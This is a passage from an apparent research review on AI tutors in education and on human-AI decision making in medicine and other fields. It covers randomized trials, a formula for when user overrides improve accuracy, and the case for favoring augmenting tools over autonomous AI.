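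Extra practice may have mattered at least as much as coaching. Of 1,414 students who described what they liked about the AI, 49% mentioned practice or exam preparation, and 2% mentioned support for critical thinking, such as getting hints before the answer. What students mentioned may not be what taught them the most. The coaching also didn't always work as planned. One instructor changed the AI's instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

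The paper does not report how many students used the tools. In interviews, 13 of the 25 instructors who had introduced AI described uneven use, and one said that some students used it a lot while the rest used it once. If use was that uneven, either the regular users gained much more than 0.32 SD or the project helped in other ways, for example by leading instructors to rethink their courses.

The main result covers 4,768 students in 44 of the trial's 67 class-terms (one class taught for one term). The researchers dropped ten class-terms because students might have been able to use AI in the exam. That makes sense for a study of unaided performance, but they had not planned the rule in advance. They also left out two classes that had introduced their tools barely or not at all, though including them gave similar results.

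A more serious concern is that the instructors designed the tools, knew when their students had them and generally set the exams. An instructor could unintentionally write an easier exam or build a practice tool that resembles the exam too closely. The researchers excluded classes whose exams had changed substantially, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Many of the tools' designers also co-wrote the paper. Exams set and marked by people who didn't know which classes had AI would provide stronger evidence.

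### Explaining the opposite results

| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| Unit randomized | Instructors (30) | Classes (55) |
| AI's behavior | Mostly answered directly | Varied, with Socratic coaching in 19 of 30 classes |
| Use | About 15% of students | Uneven, no counts |
| Main outcome | Final course grades | Exams without AI |
| Effect on outcome | −0.37 SD (same course), −0.29 SD (all courses) | +0.32 SD |
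| Participation or engagement | −0.90 SD | −0.07 SD |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two estimates, which are 0.61 SD apart. The standard error was 0.13 at the 19 universities and roughly 0.15 to 0.18 at Maryland, inferred from the reported significance level for all courses. The gap is therefore about three standard errors of the difference, which would be rare if both trials were measuring the same effect.

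But the true effects may differ less than the estimates do. If the true effect was about zero at Maryland and 0.15 SD at the other universities, neither result would be very surprising. One would also expect a tutor that 85% of students never opened to have an effect near zero.

Few Maryland students used the tutor, so its answers can't have directly harmed most of them. The contrast between the Maryland tutor, which gave answers, and the many others that asked questions may therefore not fully explain the different results. Among the Maryland students who did use the tutor, 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. A Socratic tutor might have changed what these students did, but it could have affected the others only if they had used it.

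Other trials suggest a coaching tutor can help, but by less than 0.32 SD. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in daily remedial mathematics sessions used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach rather than give answers. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy practice alone, so the coaching may have added little.

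In a five-month online Python course described by The Hechinger Report, students did better on the final exam when an AI tutor matched the difficulty of practice problems to their level than when everyone worked through a fixed sequence. An instructor who builds a practice tool for a particular class may get a similar benefit without Socratic questioning.

Access to course materials alone can't explain the contrast, because the Maryland tutor had it too. The tools at the 19 universities could fit the course more closely in other ways. Some instructors tied them to a particular case or assignment, and others had the AI use the terms and symbols from their lectures.

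Li and colleagues attribute their result to the instructors' involvement. At Maryland, instructors received a finished tool with guides, videos and weekly usage statistics, and nearly all left it answering directly. At the 19 universities, instructors had to decide what problem the AI should solve and then build it. This is the most plausible explanation for a real difference between the trials, but neither trial tested it. Testing it would require randomly giving some classes a tool designed by the instructor and others a standard one. The gain might also come from the effort instructors put into their own projects. That effort could fade once a tool was no longer new, and only three class-terms in the analysis came from a second or third use of the AI.

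### What a tutor displaces

The Maryland tutor may have lowered grades by replacing other study. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, another version of the paper, suggests in its abstract that the tutor may "displace" existing activities. The conference version uses the more cautious "reduce," which is justified because most students never opened the tutor, so it can't have taken up time they would have spent on quizzes and discussions.

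Students lose little when a chatbot replaces an instructor for some questions, such as when an assignment is due. Maryland students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions. Six of the 25 instructors interviewed at the other universities also noticed changes in how students sought help from people, and one reported fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours. Exam scores at those universities still rose, although one instructor worried about losing contact with students.

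Replacing practice may do more harm. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Franco and colleagues in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham took a short Esperanto lesson and then practiced for about 20 minutes. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those who could only browse the web, but did about as well on an exam taken without AI.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), more than 6,000 middle-school students practiced mathematics on the same website with or without AI support. Those with AI attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. AI support could therefore look harmful or helpful, depending on which of these is measured. A later test without AI is needed to show whether the better answers made up for the lost practice.

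### Offering a tool and getting people to use it well

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tried to separate access to an AI tutor from good use of it in an econometrics course at a university in Chile. Every student could use a version of ChatGPT that Gallegos had built using lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters.

Before the midterm, a random third of the students received three messages encouraging them to try the assistant. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again, and about half received three emails on how to learn with the assistant. The emails included advice to work step by step and check its answers, along with prompts for generating practice questions and feedback.

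The table shows how each set of messages changed students' reported use of the assistant and their exam results. The 95% ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Encouragement before the midterm | Guidance before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 303 | 289 |
| Ever used the assistant | 51%, plus 11 points | 49%, plus 11 points |
| Average number of uses | 1.8, plus 1.2 | 2.9, plus 1.2 |
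| Effect on exam | +0.05 SD (−0.17 to 0.28) | +0.22 SD (0.02 to 0.41) |

Guidance also raised the share of students who passed the final by about 13 percentage points, from 65%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, scores improved on questions that required written reasoning but not on multiple-choice questions, as one would expect from advice to work step by step.

Gallegos concludes that learning gains come more from guidance than from adoption. The results point that way, but the difference between the two exam effects is 0.17 SD, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance. Encouragement might have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, which may have made them more willing to act on advice.

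It is also unclear whether the guidance worked by changing how students used this assistant. Gallegos found that guidance increased reports of using it like a tutor, but 62% of the group without guidance reported using it that way, although only 49% said they had used it at all. Some students may have been describing how they used other chatbots. About 95% of the students used some general AI tool for studying, and the advice could have helped them with those too.

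In Franco and colleagues' Esperanto experiment, however, students who received brief written advice on using ChatGPT to learn did no better on the exam than students without AI. They had only one lab session to apply the advice, whereas the Chilean students could use theirs while revising for an exam they needed to pass. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction can at least improve how students prompt an AI when they want to learn. The researchers randomized all 1,024 students in a programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga, but only 431 completed every stage of the study, and they may have been the more conscientious ones.

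AI tutors can only help students who use them, and one instructor in the 19-university trial found that students used the AI only for bonus points or when the class required it. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026), 759 business students had to use a conversational AI tool before two of their case discussions, and they did so readily.

Teachers can also build a tutor into the work they set. Barshay describes Goblins, a mathematics website whose AI tutor gives step-by-step help with problems that teachers assign. Half of about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona solved at least two problems a week with it. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, but this may be because they were more motivated. Only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation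 for educational software.

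## Whether better design still helps when the AI is better than the user

Students eventually have to manage without their tutor, but most people who use AI at work can keep using it, and they care about making the right decision. If the AI is more accurate than they are, a design that makes them think for themselves can lead to fewer right decisions, even if it helps them catch some of the AI's mistakes.

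### How catching more errors can lower accuracy

A user can end up with the right answer in two ways: by keeping the AI's answer when it is right, or by finding the right answer when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The user spoils a share u of its right answers by replacing them with wrong ones, and repairs a share c of its wrong answers. The user's accuracy is then

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

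Repairing an error takes more than avoiding overreliance, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

Now suppose a new design raises c by Δc and u by Δu. Accuracy changes by (1 − a)Δc − aΔu, so the design helps only if

Δc / Δu > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. An AI that is correct 70% of the time gives 2.3 correct answers for each wrong one, and an AI that is correct 97% of the time gives 32. As the AI improves, users have more chances to override a correct answer and fewer chances to fix a wrong one.

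The table applies this to a hypothetical design that helps users correct an extra 20% of the AI's wrong answers but also leads them to change an extra 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| AI accuracy | Extra errors repaired (per 100 questions) | Extra right answers spoiled (per 100 questions) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.0 | 1.4 | +4.6 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| 91% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
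| 97% | 0.6 | 1.9 | −1.3 |

This design helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, since its effect on wrong answers is ten times its effect on right ones. It still does harm once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time, because right answers then outnumber wrong ones by more than ten to one. The same calculation gives the 76% limit in the house-price experiment, where the ratio of the two effects was only about three. A design that never led users to spoil a right answer would help at any accuracy below 100%, but the benefit would shrink as the AI improved, from 6 extra right answers per 100 questions at 70% accuracy to 0.6 at 97% and 0.2 at 99%.

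These calculations depend on users reacting the same way to a better AI. As an AI improves, its easiest mistakes may disappear first, leaving ones that users can rarely correct. Users may also learn to trust a better AI and change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones. The break-even point for a real product could therefore be higher or lower than an experiment with a weaker model suggests.

By the same formula, a person improves on the AI's result only when c/u is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 97% of the time, a user who spoils 1% of its right answers must correct about a third of its wrong ones to match the AI alone. A designer may then gain more by helping users recognize good advice than by helping them catch errors. At that accuracy, lowering u by two percentage points adds 1.9 right answers per 100, while raising c by 20 points adds only 0.6.

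### Better than people alone, worse than the AI

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. An AI that is much more accurate than its users can easily produce augmentation without synergy, as in the early experiments on explanations.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. To compare results on different scales, such as accuracy and writing quality, the researchers used Hedges' g:

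g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

With 20 people in each of two groups, the correction reduces the result by about 2%. Like the effects in the tutoring trials, g is measured in standard deviations.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

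Vaccaro and colleagues include work by a team that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two of them. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They recognized fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers and be right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. That is plausible, since someone who can barely recognize a fake review has little basis for overruling the AI.

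The combinations did worse on decisions, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), than on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis limited to generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

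| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern is the same, although the technology and the experiments are different. The shortfall looks larger in 2026, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Without eight unusual experiments, the 2026 figure would be −0.20.

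The two figures for 2026 also come from very different amounts of evidence. The comparison with people alone uses 1,955 results from 451 experiments, but only 171 of those, from 54 experiments, could be compared with the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can finish without help, such as answering exam questions, so the −0.35 may not apply to the other experiments. The method also slightly understates synergy, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, using whichever happened to score higher in the experiment as the standard sets it a little too high.

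In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI in experiments where the AI explained its answers and in those where people and the AI did different parts of the task. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone.

These links don't show that explanations or divided work caused the gains. The researchers did not randomly assign these features across the 420 papers, and they examined each feature separately. If the AIs that gave explanations tended to be more accurate, explanations would appear to help even if they did nothing. The researchers also tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. Even a real link between explanations and augmentation could arise because explanations lead people to accept more of the AI's answers.

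### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

Medicine is a useful test because the users are experts and several trials have also tested the AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases of kidney disease. They could list three possible diagnoses per case. One group worked without AI, while the other answered first, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise.

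Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for doctors with GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Doctors with GPT-5 therefore made up about half the gap between unaided doctors and GPT-5 alone.

Most of the remaining gap came from underreliance. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, but doctors corrected their answers in only 85 of them. Of the 69 initially right answers, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Those 69 appear to be all the initially right answers in the group, including ones that GPT-5 agreed with, so they don't show how often doctors resisted bad advice. Still, a design that made these doctors more skeptical could have prevented only that one error, while risking many of the 85 corrections.

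Before they saw the AI's suggestions, the doctors with AI were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The gap may be due to chance, or the doctors with AI may have made less effort because they knew help was coming. If they did make less effort, having people decide before they see the AI's suggestions becomes less useful once they get used to it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the formula. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources and could revise their own. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's counts.

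| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| AI wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Here a, the AI's accuracy, is 644/736, or 87.5%. The physicians spoiled 10.4% of the AI's right answers and repaired 33.7% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy with the AI was 0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337, or 82.6%. That was much better than the 70.8% they scored alone, but five points below the AI. To match the AI, the share of its wrong answers they repaired would have had to be seven times the share of its right answers they spoiled, but it was only about three times.

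The physicians and the AI could still have done better together than the AI did alone. The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong. If they had kept all of those answers and accepted everything the AI got right, they would have reached 94% accuracy. No design is likely to achieve that, but the 48 cases show that people who are less accurate than an AI can still know things that would improve its answers.

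The study used Llama 4, an open model. The researchers drew the study's questions from a larger set, on which the same system running on GPT-5 was right 93.0% of the time. If the physicians had treated GPT-5's answers the same way they treated Llama 4's, they would have been right about 86% of the time. They would have scored three points higher than they did with Llama 4, but trailed the AI by seven points instead of five.

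Earlier trials fit this pattern. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Their median score was 74% with their usual resources and 76% with GPT-4 added, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial on managing patients, in which doctors scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

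The interface can affect how much the AI improves users' decisions. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the system compared the doctor's assessment with the AI's and pointed out where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. The difference between doctors using this system and the AI alone could be due to chance. The trial used different cases and a different model from Goh's, so the interface may not explain the better result.

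In the newest trial, the AI was no better than the doctors. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in the European Union. The tool's first choice was right 33.3% of the time, as were the doctors who used it. Doctors with their usual resources were right 35.0% of the time. Using the tool cut the average time per case from 206 seconds to 94.

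Doctors' average confidence rose from 39% before they saw Prof. Valmed's answers to 57% afterward, although the doctors were right only a third of the time. The researchers found substantial overreliance and little underreliance, the reverse of the kidney trial. Three cases are too few to judge a product, but the contrast matters for design. Skepticism would have greatly hurt the kidney specialists' performance and might have helped these doctors, and a user can't tell whether it will help without knowing how accurate the tool is on similar cases.

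### What average accuracy leaves out

An AI that is better than its users on average can still be unreliable on some kinds of questions. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the AI's sources for 192 of the questions about skin disease. The AI correctly answered 92.9% of the questions where at least two physicians thought a source supported its answer, but only 65.8% of the rest.

If accuracy is this uneven, a single value of a is misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of routine questions and 70% of unusual ones, and 10 questions in every 100 are unusual. Its overall accuracy is about 96%, so applying the imaginary design from the first table to every question would lose about 1.1 right answers per 100 questions. Applying it only to the unusual questions would add about 0.5. That gain depends on recognizing the unusual questions in advance, which is the difficulty with any selective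 interruption.

Whether users improve on an AI also depends on the kind of errors it makes. On questions that people find easy, users can correct most of an AI's mistakes and will rarely change a right answer to a wrong one, so they may improve on even a very accurate AI. They are more likely to make the results worse on hard diagnoses, where they often can't tell whether they or the AI is right.

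Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose each AI error that the user fails to repair does L times as much harm as each right answer the user spoils. The design then helps if

Δc / Δu > a / [(1 − a)L]

With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the imaginary design becomes worthwhile once L is greater than about 3.2. A bank might accept that trade if overruling a right answer delays a legitimate payment and missing an error sends money to a thief. But high stakes alone don't justify the design. A doctor who overrules a correct cancer diagnosis may do as much harm as one who accepts a false reassurance, in which case L is close to 1.

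Some errors are more dangerous because the user is sure of them. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to use internet search alone or with an AI built for rare diseases. The 76 who finished diagnosed five cases each. The AI raised accuracy from 28.0% to 49.4%. But physicians reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses with the AI, compared with 27.1% without it.

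Combining these figures shows that the share of all cases in which a physician was both wrong and highly confident rose from about 20% to 33%, even though the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 72% to 51%. A doctor who is unsure may order another test or refer the patient, so some of the benefit of fewer errors could be lost if the remaining errors get less follow-up. The trial used written cases and did not measure what happened after the diagnosis.

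Sources can have a similar effect. In Chanda's study, physicians who started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's. Average accuracy still rose by 12 points.

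Users also know things about their goals and circumstances that the AI does not. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to recommend more tests and referrals than the treating physicians do, which raises projected costs, and that clinicians' plans are more practical. In the paper's own small study, nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of the relevant guidelines alone and 70.0% after reading an AI's recommendations. They often adopted only some of the suggestions. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases, where they presumably had less knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's recommendations.

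A score based on guidelines can't show whether this filtering was wise. If a physician leaves out a test because the patient can't afford it or has already refused it, the omission still counts as a mistake. For this decision, a should measure how often the AI's answer is right for this patient. Testing the AI on written cases that contain all the relevant facts will overstate a if the AI usually receives only some of those facts in practice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical research on language models in which the models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

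Better scores on written cases may not lead to healthier patients, either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya that randomly gave some clinical officers a language model inside the medical record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest. With so few failures in either group, even a very good tool had little room to improve the result. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether clinicians using the AI did better or worse than the AI would have done by itself.

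Users' advantage of knowing more than the AI can also shrink if the AI has access to the patient's full record or asks about cost and preferences. Users keep a firmer advantage on questions about what they want. For example, a patient is the authority on whether they prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital.

People may also want to keep their skills even if using them makes today's decisions slightly less accurate. A summary of research by epocrates, a medical reference service, warns that regular use of AI may erode the skills doctors need to supervise it. In the formula, this would lower c. If c fell from 0.30 to 0.10 while the AI was right 97% of the time, accuracy would drop by only 0.6 percentage points, so an employer who tracked results might never notice. The loss would be much larger during an outage, on a new kind of case the AI handled badly, or for a trainee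 who had never learned to do the work alone.

Whether a design prevents that loss is a separate question from whether it improves decisions made with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. A hospital could accept slightly lower accuracy on practice cases, where no patient is at risk, and let doctors use the AI's answers directly when treating patients.

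## Whether design gives augmenting tools an advantage over autonomous AI

If an AI does better alone than with its users, a company has a reason to stop building tools for them and sell an autonomous product that does the whole task. Someone who considers autonomous products riskier may want augmenting products, in which a person makes the judgment, to develop faster. Interface design looks like a cheap way to speed up their development, because it doesn't require a better model and seems to help only products that have a user.

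### Speeding up safer technologies

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold everywhere. But people can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others, an approach he called differential technological development. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

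In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to all the technologies that affect a particular risk. They suggest delaying those that increase the risk and advancing those that defend against it, improve safety, or serve as substitutes. Their first example is low-emission technology, which limits climate change. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, which they think is sometimes possible. They renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

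In these terms, an augmenting AI tool would be a substitute for autonomous products. It reduces the risk from them only if customers choose it instead, just as a wind farm reduces emissions only if it displaces a dirtier source of power.

Bostrom's paper lists both intelligence augmentation and superintelligence among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, and does not rank augmentation above AI. It includes superintelligence on the grounds that it could help with other dangers. Anyone who prefers augmenting products has to believe that a person who makes the final judgment will stop harmful mistakes that an autonomous product would act on. Whether people do so depends partly on design. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, so they would have stopped few mistakes.

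### The claim about design

Augmenting tools and autonomous AI run on the same models, so it is hard to speed up one without the other. A developer who improves a model improves both the assistant that advises a programmer and the agent that writes the program on its own.

Design seems to avoid this problem. A good interface improves a person's judgment, and an autonomous product has no such person to help, so the gain should favor augmenting products even on a shared model. The difference between the two gains is the differential edge:

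differential edge = design's gain for the augmenting product − design's gain for the autonomous product

Carro and colleagues' debates raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and lowered that of one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, by about 6, although that drop could be due to chance. As a rough estimate, the debates therefore improved people's accuracy relative to the AI judge's by about 16 points. After the debates, the AI judge was still 20 points more accurate than people.

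A differential edge measures how a design changes the gap between two products, but not which product is better. In Chanda and colleagues' study of skin disease, the physicians finished five points below the AI in accuracy. A new design would have had to add more than five points before a hospital had reason, on accuracy alone, to prefer physicians with AI to the AI by itself.

A designer who says a benefit "does not depend on the model" could mean that the design works on different models, that its benefit survives as models improve, or that autonomous products can't use it. These claims are separate, because a design could work on every chatbot available today and still stop helping once models improve, or it could help an autonomous agent as much as it helps a person.

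### Working on different models

Some designs, such as a screen that hides the AI's answer until the user has made a guess, work with any AI. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs reduced overreliance on a simulated AI. But the size of the benefit depends on the model, because guessing first exposes only the AI mistakes that the user would not also make.

Study mode depends more heavily on the model. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, the education consultant Leon Furze tried a difficult mathematics problem in study mode on two OpenAI models. The o3 model gave a short reply that prompted the user to recall related topics. GPT-4o, the default for free users, worked through the answer, much as it did with study mode turned off. This was one person's test of older models, but it shows that whether study mode withholds an answer can depend on the model.

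The same model's behavior can also change during a conversation. A high school student quoted in *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026) liked being taught step by step but found that ChatGPT sometimes stopped following the requested teaching style as a conversation grew longer.

Displays of uncertainty can be no more reliable than the estimates behind them. Poelitz and colleagues' hedges improved people's judgment when the researchers attached them only to wrong choices, but not when they placed them according to the AI's own uncertainty. A company that copied the wording of those hedges without a good way to decide where to put them would probably benefit little.

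Steyvers and colleagues found that readers generally overestimated the accuracy of several models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. This suggests that overestimation is common across models, though one remedy may not work equally well for all of them.

### Lasting as models improve

A design that helps people catch wrong answers is less useful as wrong answers become rarer, and it lowers accuracy once users make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Better models could offset part of this loss. If a model's confidence predicted its mistakes more accurately, an interface could flag fewer right answers as doubtful, and users would change fewer of them to wrong ones.

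The benefits for learning may last longer, because students eventually have to work without the AI. A student who copies from a chatbot doesn't practice, however accurate the chatbot is, and greater accuracy makes copying more tempting. Bastani and colleagues' estimates, though imprecise, imply that students would score about six points higher on the exam after using the tutor than after using an ordinary chatbot that was always right. But if autonomous products take over a task entirely, fewer people may have a reason to learn it.

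Trials with people also lag behind model releases. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on programming tutors in fall 2025 using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The Maryland trial used the same model that term. To learn whether a benefit persists with newer models, researchers would have to repeat such trials, and those models would also be outdated by the time they finished.

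### What autonomous products can borrow

An agent can use calibrated confidence to decide when to stop and check its work. In the earlier example of a calibrated AI, a user who got 12 of the 20 doubtful questions right added two right answers to the AI's total. A second model that also got 12 of them right would add the same two right answers without a user.

Developers can also automate criticism. Ghosh and colleagues asked people what an AI had assumed in a plan. A developer could ask another model the same question, then have the first AI revise the plan. In Pisan's tutor, a supervising model already checks risky replies before students see them.

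An AI can also judge a debate in place of a human reader. Claude Sonnet 4's results suggest that a method that helps people may not help an AI, but they come from one older model that could usually answer the questions without reading the debates.

Bostrom describes developments that help offense and defense equally as neutral from a security perspective. Similarly, a design that helps people and agents equally may be well worth having, but it doesn't favor augmenting tools over autonomous AI.

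An autonomous product can't use prompts that make a person commit to an answer or explain it, because it has nobody to prompt. A developer could have two models answer separately and look for disagreements, to reproduce some of the independence of a user's first guess. But this would not supply what only the user knows, such as something a patient mentioned in an earlier conversation, and it would teach the user nothing. The claim that design favors augmenting tools is therefore strongest when the user has knowledge the AI lacks or is trying to learn.

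Even then, the two kinds of product can overlap, because a company can add a learning feature to a largely autonomous product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "Explanatory" mode in which it explains its decisions as it writes code. The Star's *Anthropic is making it easier to learn how to code* (2025) compares this to a senior developer talking a junior one through the work. The user may learn something from the explanations, but the agent still makes the decisions.

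The table applies the three tests to the main designs. Several entries are inferences from the experiments, because few researchers have tested a design on successive models or given it to an agent.

| Design | Works on different models? | As models improve | Can an autonomous product use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User answers first | Yes, but the benefit depends on the model's mistakes | Benefit shrinks and may become harm | No, though it can compare two models' answers |
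| Confidence display | Only if the model's estimates are good | Fewer errors to find, but estimates may improve | Yes, to decide when to check |
| Questions about the AI's assumptions | Probably | Untested | Yes, if another model answers them |
| Arguments on both sides | Only if the model can argue both well | Helps less if readers usually start out right | Possibly, but one AI judge did no better |
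| Hints instead of answers | Only if the model follows the instructions | Benefit for learning may last | No, because nobody is there to learn |

### Study mode and its rivals

OpenAI launched study mode on July 29, 2025, for free and paying ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it consisted of custom instructions for existing models. The company chose this method because it could change the instructions quickly in response to feedback, even though the method led to some inconsistent behavior and mistakes. It planned to train study mode's behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked best.

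Rivals had similar products within months. Anthropic had already introduced a learning mode for its chatbot Claude in April 2025, but only for university students and staff. By August 19 it had opened the mode to everyone, The Star reported. Google's chatbot Gemini had a version called Guided Learning by October, when *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) described it as explaining concepts gradually and checking the user's understanding with short prompts.

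Furze notes that dozens of smaller companies had already built Socratic chatbots on OpenAI's models, and sees study mode as OpenAI's attempt to win back their customers. A company whose product is mainly a set of instructions for a model has little protection if the model's supplier writes similar ones.

When rivals copy a design, the firm that introduced it loses its advantage, but copying can increase the advantage of augmenting products as a class. Suppose a firm with 10% of the market adds a design that 20% of its users keep turned on. The design reaches 2% of all users. If every rival copies it and gets the same uptake, it reaches 20%.

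This helps anyone who wants to favor augmentation, but it weakens the incentive for firms and investors to fund such designs, because whoever pays for the experiments may keep little of the benefit. Universities and public funders could pay for this research without needing to profit from it, so it is a plausible target for differential development.

Training the behavior into a model, as OpenAI planned, would make it harder to copy. A rival can write similar instructions in an afternoon, but training takes more data, money and skill. The firm might then keep its advantage longer, but the design would spread more slowly and depend more on a particular model.

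### Whether people use it

Learning modes are easy to copy, but they are also easy to turn off. OpenAI presents the ability to switch modes during a conversation as a benefit, and Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* notes that people can turn off Claude's learning mode at any time. A frustrated student can therefore get the answer in seconds.

People may even avoid a design they like. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (2026), students who had to use an interactive worked example with AI support found it easy to use, but few chose it when they could pick their own materials. An ordinary worked example gave them the complete solution immediately. The researchers suggest that students weighed effort against immediate benefit, though they did not measure this. Good ratings from people who had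 to use a tool are therefore weak evidence that people would choose it. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs didn't even get better ratings than ordinary interfaces.

The share of students who use AI course tutors varies widely. According to *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026), 60.8% of 11,406 students tried an AI tutor, compared with about 15% in the Maryland trial. Those who tried it had a median of five sessions, and the number of users peaked early in the semester. Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses were 20 percentage points less likely to try it than other students.

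In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analyzed what students asked chatbots in 500 conversations. Of these, 400 were with optional tools that guided students or helped them practice and reflect. The other 100 came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted assistant for all their coursework.

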